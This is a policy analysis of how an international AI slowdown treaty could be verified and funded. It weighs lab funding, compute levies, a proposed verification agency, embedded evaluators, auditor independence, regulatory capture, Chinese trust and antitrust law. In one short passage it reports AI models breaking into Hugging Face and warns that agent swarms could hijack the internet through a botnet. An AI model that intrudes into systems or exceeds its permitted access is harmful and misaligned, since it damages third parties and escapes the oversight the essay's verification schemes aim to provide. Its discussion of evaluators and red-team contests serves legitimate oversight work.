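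The two sides are partly talking about different agreements. IFP is considering a narrow one that protects secrets, while AI Frontiers would accept much more exposure to get a slowdown quickly. A government that lacks verification instruments could admit foreign inspectors instead, but only if it wanted the treaty badly enough. With better instruments, it could accept a treaty it wanted less. Technology and political will can therefore partly substitute for each other, though no instrument helps with a government that wants no limits at all.

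If inadequate verification technology is the main obstacle to a treaty, governments should be willing to sign agreements that they can already verify, such as advance notice of training runs at large, known data centres. The United States and China haven't announced such an agreement. This suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of political will, although the two governments may think that such an agreement would achieve too little to be worth the trouble.

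Spending is another clue, because a government that sincerely blamed the technology for the lack of a treaty would presumably pay to improve it. The US government increased its funding of seismology more than twentyfold within a couple of years because it thought detection was holding up a treaty, or at least because it wanted to know what the Soviets were testing. IFP finds that no organisation has a mandate to get AI verification ready for use.

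The best test would be for governments to state in advance the performance they require. They might ask for a 90 percent chance of detecting a forbidden training run within a week, with a stated rate of false alarms, and let a hostile team try to beat the equipment. If the equipment passed and negotiations moved forward, that would support IFP's view. If officials responded by raising the standard, that would support Panda and McKeon's. Evidence can change a government's position, as it did when the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven. But a government can also find new reasons for doubt, as Washington did in the 1980s.

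*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once political will appears. The missile crisis shows why this could matter. It made both superpowers much more willing to compromise, and they signed a treaty nine months later. Vela was then only about four years old, and Washington was not yet convinced it could police underground tests. Better seismology might not have won over the Senate, but without it opponents of a complete ban had an easy argument. An AI disaster could create a similar opening, and nine months would be too short to design a secure chip, let alone install millions of them.

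## Why should AI laboratories pay for verification, and what would it cost?

The US government paid for Project Vela because it considered detecting Soviet nuclear tests part of its job. No organisation has the equivalent job for AI, and governments could decide they want a treaty long before anyone has built the tools to verify compliance. Some people therefore want the AI laboratories to pay for those tools now.

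Tim Fist of IFP comes close to this position in the Center for Humane Technology interview. He thinks government should support much of the fundamental research, but he expects industry to do most of the work and notes that the laboratories have the budgets for it. *An IAEA for AI* (2026), an unsigned open letter published on 9 June, more bluntly asks Anthropic to put up about a billion dollars to start an international verification agency.

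The case for laboratory funding combines several claims, and it's possible to accept some of them and reject others:

- Laboratories create the risk that a treaty would reduce.
- They say they would slow down if their rivals verifiably did the same.
- They have the chips, the engineers and the money.
- Governments move slowly.
- The tools take years to mature.
- A laboratory that pays for verification makes its support for pacing more believable.

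### Do the laboratories owe the money?

Companies that create a danger often have to pay to control it, as the owners of chemical plants do. AI laboratories hardly deny that they are creating a danger. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own models and found three similar incidents, according to IFP. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

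This is a good reason to make laboratories pay, but it supports a tax at least as well as a voluntary contribution. A tax might be fairer, because under a voluntary scheme the least responsible company can pay nothing. The principle also covers the companies that sell the chips or rent out the data centres. Fist says he has heard less desire for a way to slow down from the chip industry than from the laboratories.

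By mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they would support having the option of a global slowdown. In September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that the leading companies could in theory slow their own models at any time, but that their proposals depend on everyone acting together. Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings that could set records, though OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it worked on safety.

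If a lack of verification is really what stops the laboratories from slowing down, they should be willing to pay a lot for verification. But a company can support having the option to slow down without promising to use it. It could help build the tools and then decide they weren't good enough, much as Washington kept finding new doubts about seismology.

Even a sincere laboratory might leave its rivals to pay for verification. Suppose reliable verification is worth $100 million a year to each of four laboratories and costs $130 million a year to develop. The work is worth doing, because the total benefit of $400 million far exceeds the cost. But a laboratory that paid for all of it would lose $30 million a year, while the other three would each gain $100 million without paying. If the four split the cost equally, each would pay $32.5 million and come out $67.5 million ahead. Self-interest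 therefore gives laboratories a much stronger reason to contribute to a joint fund than to pay for verification alone.

### Chips, engineers and money

IFP considers access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck for people who build verification tools. A government could buy the hardware, but it would still need to know how a laboratory spreads a large training run over its chips, which laboratories keep secret. Without this knowledge, engineers may design a device that works in a test but is useless in a real data centre.

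However, laboratories don't own all the computers they use. Fist estimates that big cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google use around 70 percent of the AI chips that NVIDIA designs and TSMC makes. A laboratory that rents its chips can't let an inspector clamp a meter to the power cables unless the cloud company that owns them agrees. The cloud companies would therefore need to take part in verification, and arguably to pay.

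The shortage of people may be harder to fix than the shortage of money. Fist says he has probably met everyone who works on the engineering side of AI verification, fewer than 50 people. Expanding the field to 200 would take about 150 recruits, or about 3 percent of the 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues count at the leading AI companies. The laboratories could lend that many people, but some would lack the right skills. Fist says thousands of people elsewhere already work on related problems, such as whether an attacker can extract the secret key from a chip. A laboratory might help more by paying some of these people than by reassigning its own staff.

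### Could the work wait for governments?

Recent American experience supports the claim that governments move slowly. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to collect information privately from frontier developers. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but never finalised it. The government's main office for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million, according to Fist. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year.

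Governments can also be quick, as the US government was with Project Vela. The National Science Foundation has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme that funds research that universities and companies can't easily do. IFP says X-Labs could support AI verification without another vote in Congress, so the delay comes partly from a lack of interest. Laboratories could lobby to raise that interest, which might achieve more than paying for the research themselves.

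The claim that tools take years to mature is well supported for secure chips, which need at least two years to spread after the design is finished. Extra money wouldn't shorten that time by much, but it could pay for several designs at once. It would make more difference for power meters and network taps, which small teams can build and test in months.

The tools would have other uses even if no treaty ever came, so the spending might not be wasted. IFP suggests that companies could verify to each other that nobody was training frontier models on certain dangerous data, such as research on making viruses more harmful. Each company might find this precaution too costly to take alone, but worthwhile if its rivals took it too.

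### Does paying make a promise believable?

The laboratories have a credibility problem. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Paying for verification might seem like a good way to answer this criticism, since it costs more than making a statement.

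A payment is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company wouldn't make it. Suppose a laboratory doesn't intend to slow down, but good publicity and friendlier regulators are worth $200 million to it. It would still pay $130 million for verification research, so the payment wouldn't be evidence that it intended to slow down.

Paying for verification is rather weak evidence that a laboratory means to keep an agreement, and opening its data centres to inspectors is much better evidence. Any laboratory that agreed to inspections would lose some privacy and some of its engineers' time, but one that meant to cheat would also risk getting caught.

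### Research, data centres and inspectors

"Paying for verification" could mean funding research, installing equipment in a laboratory's own data centres, or funding the organisation that carries out inspections. The case for laboratories paying is different for each.

Research is the easiest verification expense to justify. If a laboratory pays for a better power meter and the designers publish the plans, engineers in any country can look for flaws. Rivals benefit too, which is good for the world but gives each laboratory a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

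A laboratory has to take part in verifying its own data centres, because outsiders can't install anything there without permission. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could set up a scheme to verify each other. They would build a data centre, train some models in it, and work out what each could prove to the other about how it had used the chips. Governments could then judge a working example without anyone having to sign a treaty first. But Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

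Installing verification equipment could also cost far more than developing it. If a laboratory spends $20 billion a year on computing and the equipment slows its chips by 1 percent, the laboratory loses the equivalent of $200 million a year. Engineers could measure the actual slowdown in a trial data centre before negotiations start.

An inspectorate is the hardest kind of verification for a laboratory to justify financing. Inspectors might have to accuse the company that pays them, and a rival government would worry about that conflict of interest even if the inspectors were honest. States usually pay for inspectorates, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty. A laboratory could perhaps pay to start one, with governments taking over the funding later. Under the June letter's proposal, Anthropic would instead pay first, and other frontier developers would also contribute.

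### A billion dollars for a new agency

The letter is addressed to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, whose essay for the Anthropic Institute, "When AI builds itself", called for a verifiable way to coordinate a slowdown. The letter's anonymous author asks who would run such a mechanism and how to pay for it without destroying its neutrality. The author discloses that they drafted the letter with Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models.

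The proposal is to create an International AI Verification Agency. Like the IAEA, it would have its own founding statute, so a veto in the UN Security Council couldn't abolish it. Chips would report the size of large training runs without revealing the models. The agency would begin by commissioning the tools its inspectors would later use. The proposal starts with the agency because states have historically taken about a decade to agree to such a body, whereas engineers can develop a method quickly.

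Both estimates seem doubtful. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it came into existence in July 1957, although its full inspection rules for states without nuclear weapons date only from the early 1970s. Secure chips could take many years. A new agency might well exist before the tools do, but that is no reason to delay the research until the agency exists.

Under the proposal, Anthropic would provide the first billion dollars, and two measures are meant to stop it from controlling the result. The first would make a financial contribution a condition of being recognised as a legitimate frontier developer. Under the second, a third party would hold Anthropic's money in escrow until a set number of other contributors had joined, so that Anthropic would not have to act alone.

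Escrow is a sensible way to deal with rivals who would rather not pay. But broad contributions wouldn't necessarily prevent one donor from dominating, as the author thinks they would. If Anthropic gave $1 billion and three others gave $10 million each, Anthropic would still supply 97 percent of the money. To limit Anthropic's share to half, the agency would have to require the other three to give $1 billion between them.

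Escrow could also cause delay. If too few contributors joined, the money would never pay for any engineering, but Anthropic would still have received the publicity. A deadline would help, as would immediately releasing some of the money for research that doesn't depend on the agency.

It's also unclear who would decide which companies count as legitimate. Until governments backed the agency, a company that refused to pay would lose only some reputation. If governments did back it, the fee could become a barrier to new competitors unless it rose with a company's compute use. The author admits that the plan doesn't secure the great powers' consent and that enforcement against a determined state would remain hard.

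### The AI Verification Consortium

IFP proposes the AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), a public-private partnership that CAISI would lead jointly with industry. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include it among the measures they consider worth taking even if the risks turn out to be small.

AIVEC would first decide which facts about AI work its members want to be able to verify, and by when. It would then give grants to technical teams and track whether they were likely to finish in time. It would also advise diplomats on what the tools could do, which should reduce the risk that engineers build the wrong ones.

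Its most practical job would be to set up test clusters. AI and cloud companies would supply the hardware, and teams from government, industry and nonprofits would use it to build verification devices and try to break them. Outside researchers often can't do this today because companies that rent out chips don't usually let customers open the servers and tamper with them.

AIVEC would also run prize competitions. The simplest would set a well-defined problem, such as recognising a disguised training run from power readings, and pay anyone who solved it. IFP cites the ZPrize competitions, which paid more than $4 million for faster versions of a cryptographic technique that proves a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents. Average speeds improved 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category improved up to 150 times. The technique is still far too slow for frontier AI, so a similar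 contest might be good value.

A larger contest would imitate a treaty. Each team would get a small cluster, using less than a megawatt, and a budget for verification equipment. The teams would make mock agreements, such as a promise to run finished models and not train new ones. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Lucid Computing and others are already developing such a contest. It would expose weak equipment quickly. But contestants presumably wouldn't use tactics such as blackmailing employees, and IFP accepts that no contest can match what a hostile intelligence service would do.

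Finally, AIVEC would coordinate building a pilot data centre to test all the equipment together, because a meter and a network tap that each work well separately may still leave a gap between them, or slow the computers too much when combined. Intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the checks.

IFP thinks philanthropists could run AIVEC without any government, but it gives three reasons to involve the US government. Leading AI companies may not collaborate closely unless a government brings them together. Officials know what an international agreement would have to verify. And a government that takes part from the beginning is more likely to trust the results.

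The last reason could work against the project abroad, since Beijing may distrust equipment that an American agency helped design. IFP acknowledges this, but thinks starting quickly matters more than involving other countries from the beginning. CAISI would also need many more people, because 30 staff can't both test every new frontier model and run AIVEC.

AIVEC seems more practical than the agency in the letter. Laboratories would mostly contribute hardware and knowledge, philanthropists would pay for the prizes, and federal agencies would fund the basic science. A coordinator could also ask all the laboratories to contribute at the same time, so none would have to go first. But AIVEC would only develop the tools, so governments would still have to create and pay for an inspectorate.

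### What would it cost?

IFP gives prices for the hardware but no total for AIVEC. It also cites RAND estimates for a data centre secure enough to protect valuable models from foreign spies. That data centre would be separate from the verifiable pilot, because some verification equipment gives attackers extra ways in, but the estimates give a rough idea of what a specialised data centre costs.

| Item | Approximate cost |
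|---|---|
| One advanced AI server | hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| One rack-scale system | over $3 million |
| An ideal cluster for prototypes | perhaps tens of millions |
| Secure data centre, proof of concept | $37–50 million |
| Secure data centre, full scale | $277–345 million |

A serious research programme might buy ten racks at $3 million each and employ 200 people at $500,000 each, including their offices and equipment.

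| Part of the programme | Calculation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 10 × $3 million | $30 million |
| Staff | 200 × $500,000 | $100 million |
| Total | | $130 million |

If Anthropic takes in $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, the programme would cost it about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The billion dollars in the June letter would be about 1.5 percent.

Revenue can make a company look richer than it is. If Anthropic also has an operating loss of $570 million a quarter, paying for the programme, at $32.5 million a quarter, would increase that loss by about 6 percent. The letter calls a billion dollars a rounding error, but it would be nearly twice the quarterly loss. On these figures Anthropic could afford the research programme, and probably the billion if it were spread over several years, but its investors would notice the cost.

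The programme would be good value for the world if it worked. It would cost $530 million over five years if the racks lasted that long. Suppose governments have a 10 percent chance of agreeing on a treaty in that time, and having the tools ready would let the treaty start earlier. If an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, well below Amodei's "hundreds of billions", the programme would pay for itself as long as the earlier start had about a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the disaster. Most of that benefit would go to people outside the laboratory, so its shareholders might still object.

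A working inspectorate would cost more than the research. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests spends around $130 million a year, the same as the hypothetical research programme, and governments have also put a billion dollars into its network. The IAEA's regular budget has recently been a little over €400 million a year. Roughly €160 million of that pays for nuclear verification, including inspectors, laboratories and cameras.

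As a rough comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections a year, at around €53,000 each including everything that supports them. At that price, the 10,000 chip inspections a year in Fist's estimate would cost more than €500 million. Counting chips may well be cheaper than measuring plutonium, but these inspections would only confirm where the chips were, not what they were doing.

Fitting verification equipment to existing chips would add a large one-off cost. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. If the equipment cost 1 percent of that per chip, fitting it to the world's 20 million AI chips would cost about $6 billion. The total could be much lower if one device could cover a whole rack, or much higher if owners had to replace their chips. One laboratory could fund the research, but a worldwide system would need money from governments or the whole industry.

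### What have the laboratories paid for?

Fist said in mid-2026 that the frontier laboratories had made statements about verification but no commitments. Anthropic has since committed money and access, mostly to have outsiders evaluate its own models.

On 12 September, Amodei promised employee-like access to outsiders called embedded evaluators. They can watch models during training, follow release decisions, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing.

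Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it, and Faculty's staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether they behave as intended.

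Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but neither source exists yet. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than the $130 million research programme and more than the whole annual budget for monitoring nuclear tests. The total also happens to match the billion dollars in the June letter. But the investment is only expected so far, and very little of it may help to verify a treaty. An evaluator from Accenture can tell the public whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but Beijing would want its own inspectors, or at least inspectors it had helped to choose.

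The second team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's staff had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish their risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace, and can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

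An early case shows how hard it is to publish evidence from inside a laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. A foreign government would be unlikely to accept a treaty on those terms, because it would have to take the evaluators' word for the most important facts.

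Even so, embedded evaluators could help with a treaty later. Nobody has yet set standards for what they may see or must report, and whole-lab inspectors would need such standards too. If METR and Anthropic can agree on how to examine a training run without copying its secrets, treaty negotiators could use the same procedure, much as chemical weapons negotiators learned from trial inspections at working plants.

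Anthropic's rivals have mostly offered support and cooperation. In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that by September, OpenAI had been working with the other two on safety for several weeks. The three were also discussing a new industry body that could set common safety standards, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Anthropic and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

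| Company | Support for slowing or coordinating | Money or access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | called for the option of a verifiable pause | at least $1 billion expected over five years for evaluation; employee-like access for METR |
| OpenAI | Altman backs pacing; proposed limits on capability | joint safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | supports having the option to slow down | joint safety work with Anthropic and OpenAI |
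| SpaceXAI | Musk says AI needs to slow down | no pledge accompanied his statement |
| Meta | its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" | the letter asked companies for no money |

None of these commitments is a dedicated fund for verifying an international treaty. The two hardware pilots that Amodo describes would be obvious recipients for such a fund. Amodo mentions government funding for the team that attacks Lucid's equipment, but no contribution from a laboratory.

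Laboratory employees have been giving their own money to related work. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees, 6 percent from OpenAI employees, and nothing directly from the companies, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". If each gave $100,000, which some could easily afford after a stock market listing, they would cover the first year of the $130 million programme without waiting for their employers.

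## Can verification be trusted if the laboratories pay for it?

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors, which gives an inspector who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and found that auditors became much more honest when they were chosen and paid differently.

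### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required heavily polluting factories in Gujarat to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can bar dishonest auditors and shut down factories. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

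The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to these factories to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more. The other 240 factories went on hiring their own auditors, and the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of those factories too.

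| | Factory chose and paid its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and paid from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' soot readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' soot readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Auditors who invented a number apparently preferred that range because it met the limit but wasn't low enough to look suspicious.

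Some audit firms worked for both groups in the same year and reported more honestly at the factories the researchers had assigned to them. The difference therefore came from the system rather than from better auditors.

The factories with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up their waste water. Some of this difference comes from a few extreme readings, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories risked the most from an honest report.

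Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers doubt that a central pool would achieve much by itself, since a factory that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one. Anthropic's view is that a pooled fund should eventually pay its evaluators, but if Anthropic still chose them, the pool might not make them much more independent.

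### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the biggest agencies charge the borrowers. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 on how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt products was more accurate than the business-minded team that issued them. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades.

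Governments responded with fairly small reforms. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge in advance, which makes it harder for a borrower to withhold payment over a bad rating. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but this didn't become law. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

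### Would AI inspectors behave the same way?

Leniency is probably a greater danger in AI because evaluators have so few clients. An audit team in Gujarat could work for up to 15 factories, while an evaluator of frontier laboratories might have four clients and could lose a quarter of its income if one left.

The remedies from Gujarat would suit measurements and calculations better than judgements. A second team can repeat a power measurement or recompute another sample of records, much as the colleges measured the same chimneys again. It's harder to check a judgement, such as METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Two honest teams might disagree about that, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage them to copy each other.

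Repeating a fifth of the measurements may also be too little. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, the colleges had an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. For a single false reading, the chance was only 20 percent, and a laboratory might need only one false report about one training run.

Random assignment requires plenty of qualified inspectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas Fist counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work on the engineering of AI verification. Factories in Gujarat also feared the regulator, which had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest reports on AI laboratories would have less effect if nobody could act on them.

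All this evidence concerns people who judge whoever pays them. An engineer who uses a laboratory's money to develop a better power meter isn't judging the laboratory, and other people can test the meter. Laboratory money is therefore much less worrying in research than in inspection, though a laboratory could still steer the research towards methods it finds convenient.

### Who gets to write the rules?

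Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to serve itself. In September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Amodei of this over his call for a slowdown. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the biggest AI companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety to justify it. He thinks looking like the safest bet helps them attract investors and computing deals that smaller rivals then can't get.

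Chinese analysts make a similar argument in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Liu Dian of Fudan University expects safety tests and outside audits to slow the leading companies less than their competitors, because the leaders can absorb the cost. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences sees a fight over who sets the rules for the global industry. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, and the article promotes Chinese open models, so the newspaper isn't a neutral source. But it points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying enormous amounts of compute.

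Whether the complaint about costs holds depends on how a scheme charges its members. A flat fee of $10 million a year would be about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million a year. A fee based on compute would avoid most of this problem.

Laboratories that pay for verification could also influence what it measures. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that the companies were talking about existential risk at the expense of existing dangers, such as military AI that helps to kill people. A research programme financed by laboratories might develop ways to measure training runs without developing any to check how armies use the finished models.

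Spending on verification could also help companies put off binding rules, by letting them tell legislators that the problem is already under control. For now, the spending probably isn't causing much delay, because the Trump administration opposes such rules anyway.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI itself argues that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms" and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* contrasts this with Anthropic's proposal, made a day later, for laboratories to coordinate a pause and check on each other. OpenAI has also acknowledged that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today.

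OpenAI's plan would still leave the companies a good deal of control. Each large developer would hire its own auditor once a year, as the factories in Gujarat did. Organisations certified by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would also carry out regular technical assessments. Certification offers some protection, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too. CAISI would test the most capable models before release but could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The plan does include public grants for assessment organisations, which would make them less dependent on the laboratories.

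### Would Beijing trust American equipment?

A Chinese official would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device that an American AI company had paid for. The device would sit inside Chinese data centres, and its sponsor would compete directly with the companies being monitored. Amodei's essay also argues that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous and supports continued controls on chip exports. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that such demands are really meant to preserve the American advantage.

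The analysts' comments in the article suggest that a laboratory's sponsorship would make Beijing less likely to accept a verification device. The comments are only indirect evidence, because none of the analysts discusses a particular device.

US government sponsorship would have a similar problem. *An IAEA for AI* argues that national AI safety institutes aren't neutral enough for one great power to accept verification by another's. The plan described in Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts To Develop Technical Standards* (2026) could face this objection. In July, Altman had proposed an international body above the laboratories, modeled partly on the IAEA and aviation safety rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). China would probably accept an international body more readily than a US-sponsored one, if China had a real share in running it.

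### What does competition law allow?

Laboratories that pay for verification together may also want to slow down together, but a joint slowdown is risky under US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal whatever the justification, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might put a coordinated pause in this second category.

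Felstead analyses versions of a scheme in which one developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and others then stop work on similar models. The last three rows of the table follow his analysis. The first two rows reflect American laws that give joint research and standards bodies some protection.

| What the laboratories do | Antitrust risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| research verification tools together | fairly low | notifying the government, which limits damages |
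| agree on standards for the tools | low if the standards don't shut out rivals | an open standards body |
| each decide separately whether to pause | low | little needed |
| each hire the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | moderate | official guidance |
| promise each other to pause | high | a law that requires the pause |

Commitments, notices to other laboratories and penalties for defectors would help hold the laboratories to a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove in court that an agreement existed. Felstead doubts that safety would be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would endanger the public.

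Companies have reason to worry even about lawsuits they might win, because they could face years of litigation and have to pay triple damages if they lose. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused four companies of already agreeing to slow down, at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). OpenAI has told reporters that it discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, and separately that it recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company may decide to pause by itself, but a plaintiff could try to use such discussions as evidence that it paused by agreement.

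Verification tools could reduce part of the competition-law risk. If OpenAI and Anthropic verified each other's data centres directly, each might learn the other's plans, and competition authorities dislike competitors sharing such information. A sealed system that reported only whether someone had broken a rule would reveal much less, though it wouldn't make an illegal agreement legal.

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan on antitrust grounds, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. These would reassure companies, but they don't stop private lawsuits, and Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Formal guidance could explain when a pause would come under the rule of reason. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government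 approve some voluntary agreements for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, though nobody has tested whether an AI pause would qualify. If Congress ordered developers to stop at a certain level of danger, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had earlier tried to include an exemption in a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).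 Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of unnamed antitrust experts also mostly opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law.

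The experts' position seems sensible, because a broad exemption would protect ordinary collusion as well as safety work, while guidance would help with the doubtful cases in the middle of the table. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown, but it is a rather weak excuse for not funding verification research.

### Which safeguards would work?

Payment by the inspected party doesn't always corrupt an inspector. The states that the IAEA inspects also fund it, but a formula sets each state's contribution and no state can switch to a more lenient agency. Compulsory fees from national banks likewise fund the US office that supervises them. Its weakness was that a bank could switch to another regulator, much as Gujarat's factories could choose their auditors. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched in 2007, shortly before it collapsed.

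A compulsory levy on compute would therefore be the best protection against pressure from donors, provided that companies couldn't choose who collected it or who inspected them. The $130 million research programme costed earlier would come to about $6.50 a year for each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, and even the €500 million a year for inspecting chips would add only €25 per chip. The obstacle is political, since only governments can impose a levy. Laboratories could lobby for one, and critics would have a good argument against a laboratory that made donations while opposing a levy.

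A pooled fund could start sooner. *An IAEA for AI* compares the danger of relying on one donor to concerns about the Gates Foundation's influence over the World Health Organization, and argues that the danger is greater when the donor is also being regulated. A fund with several donors would be safer, but each could still threaten to leave, so the donors should commit the money irrevocably for several years and give up any say over who receives it.

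Laboratories could make evaluators more independent without a new law by letting somebody else choose them. For example, a panel that no laboratory controlled could assign METR to repeat a random sample of Accenture's tests at Anthropic, then publish how often the results matched. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, repeat checks by a second team seem more practical than random assignment across the industry. Repeat checks also have the best experimental support of all the safeguards, though only for things that two teams can measure in the same way.

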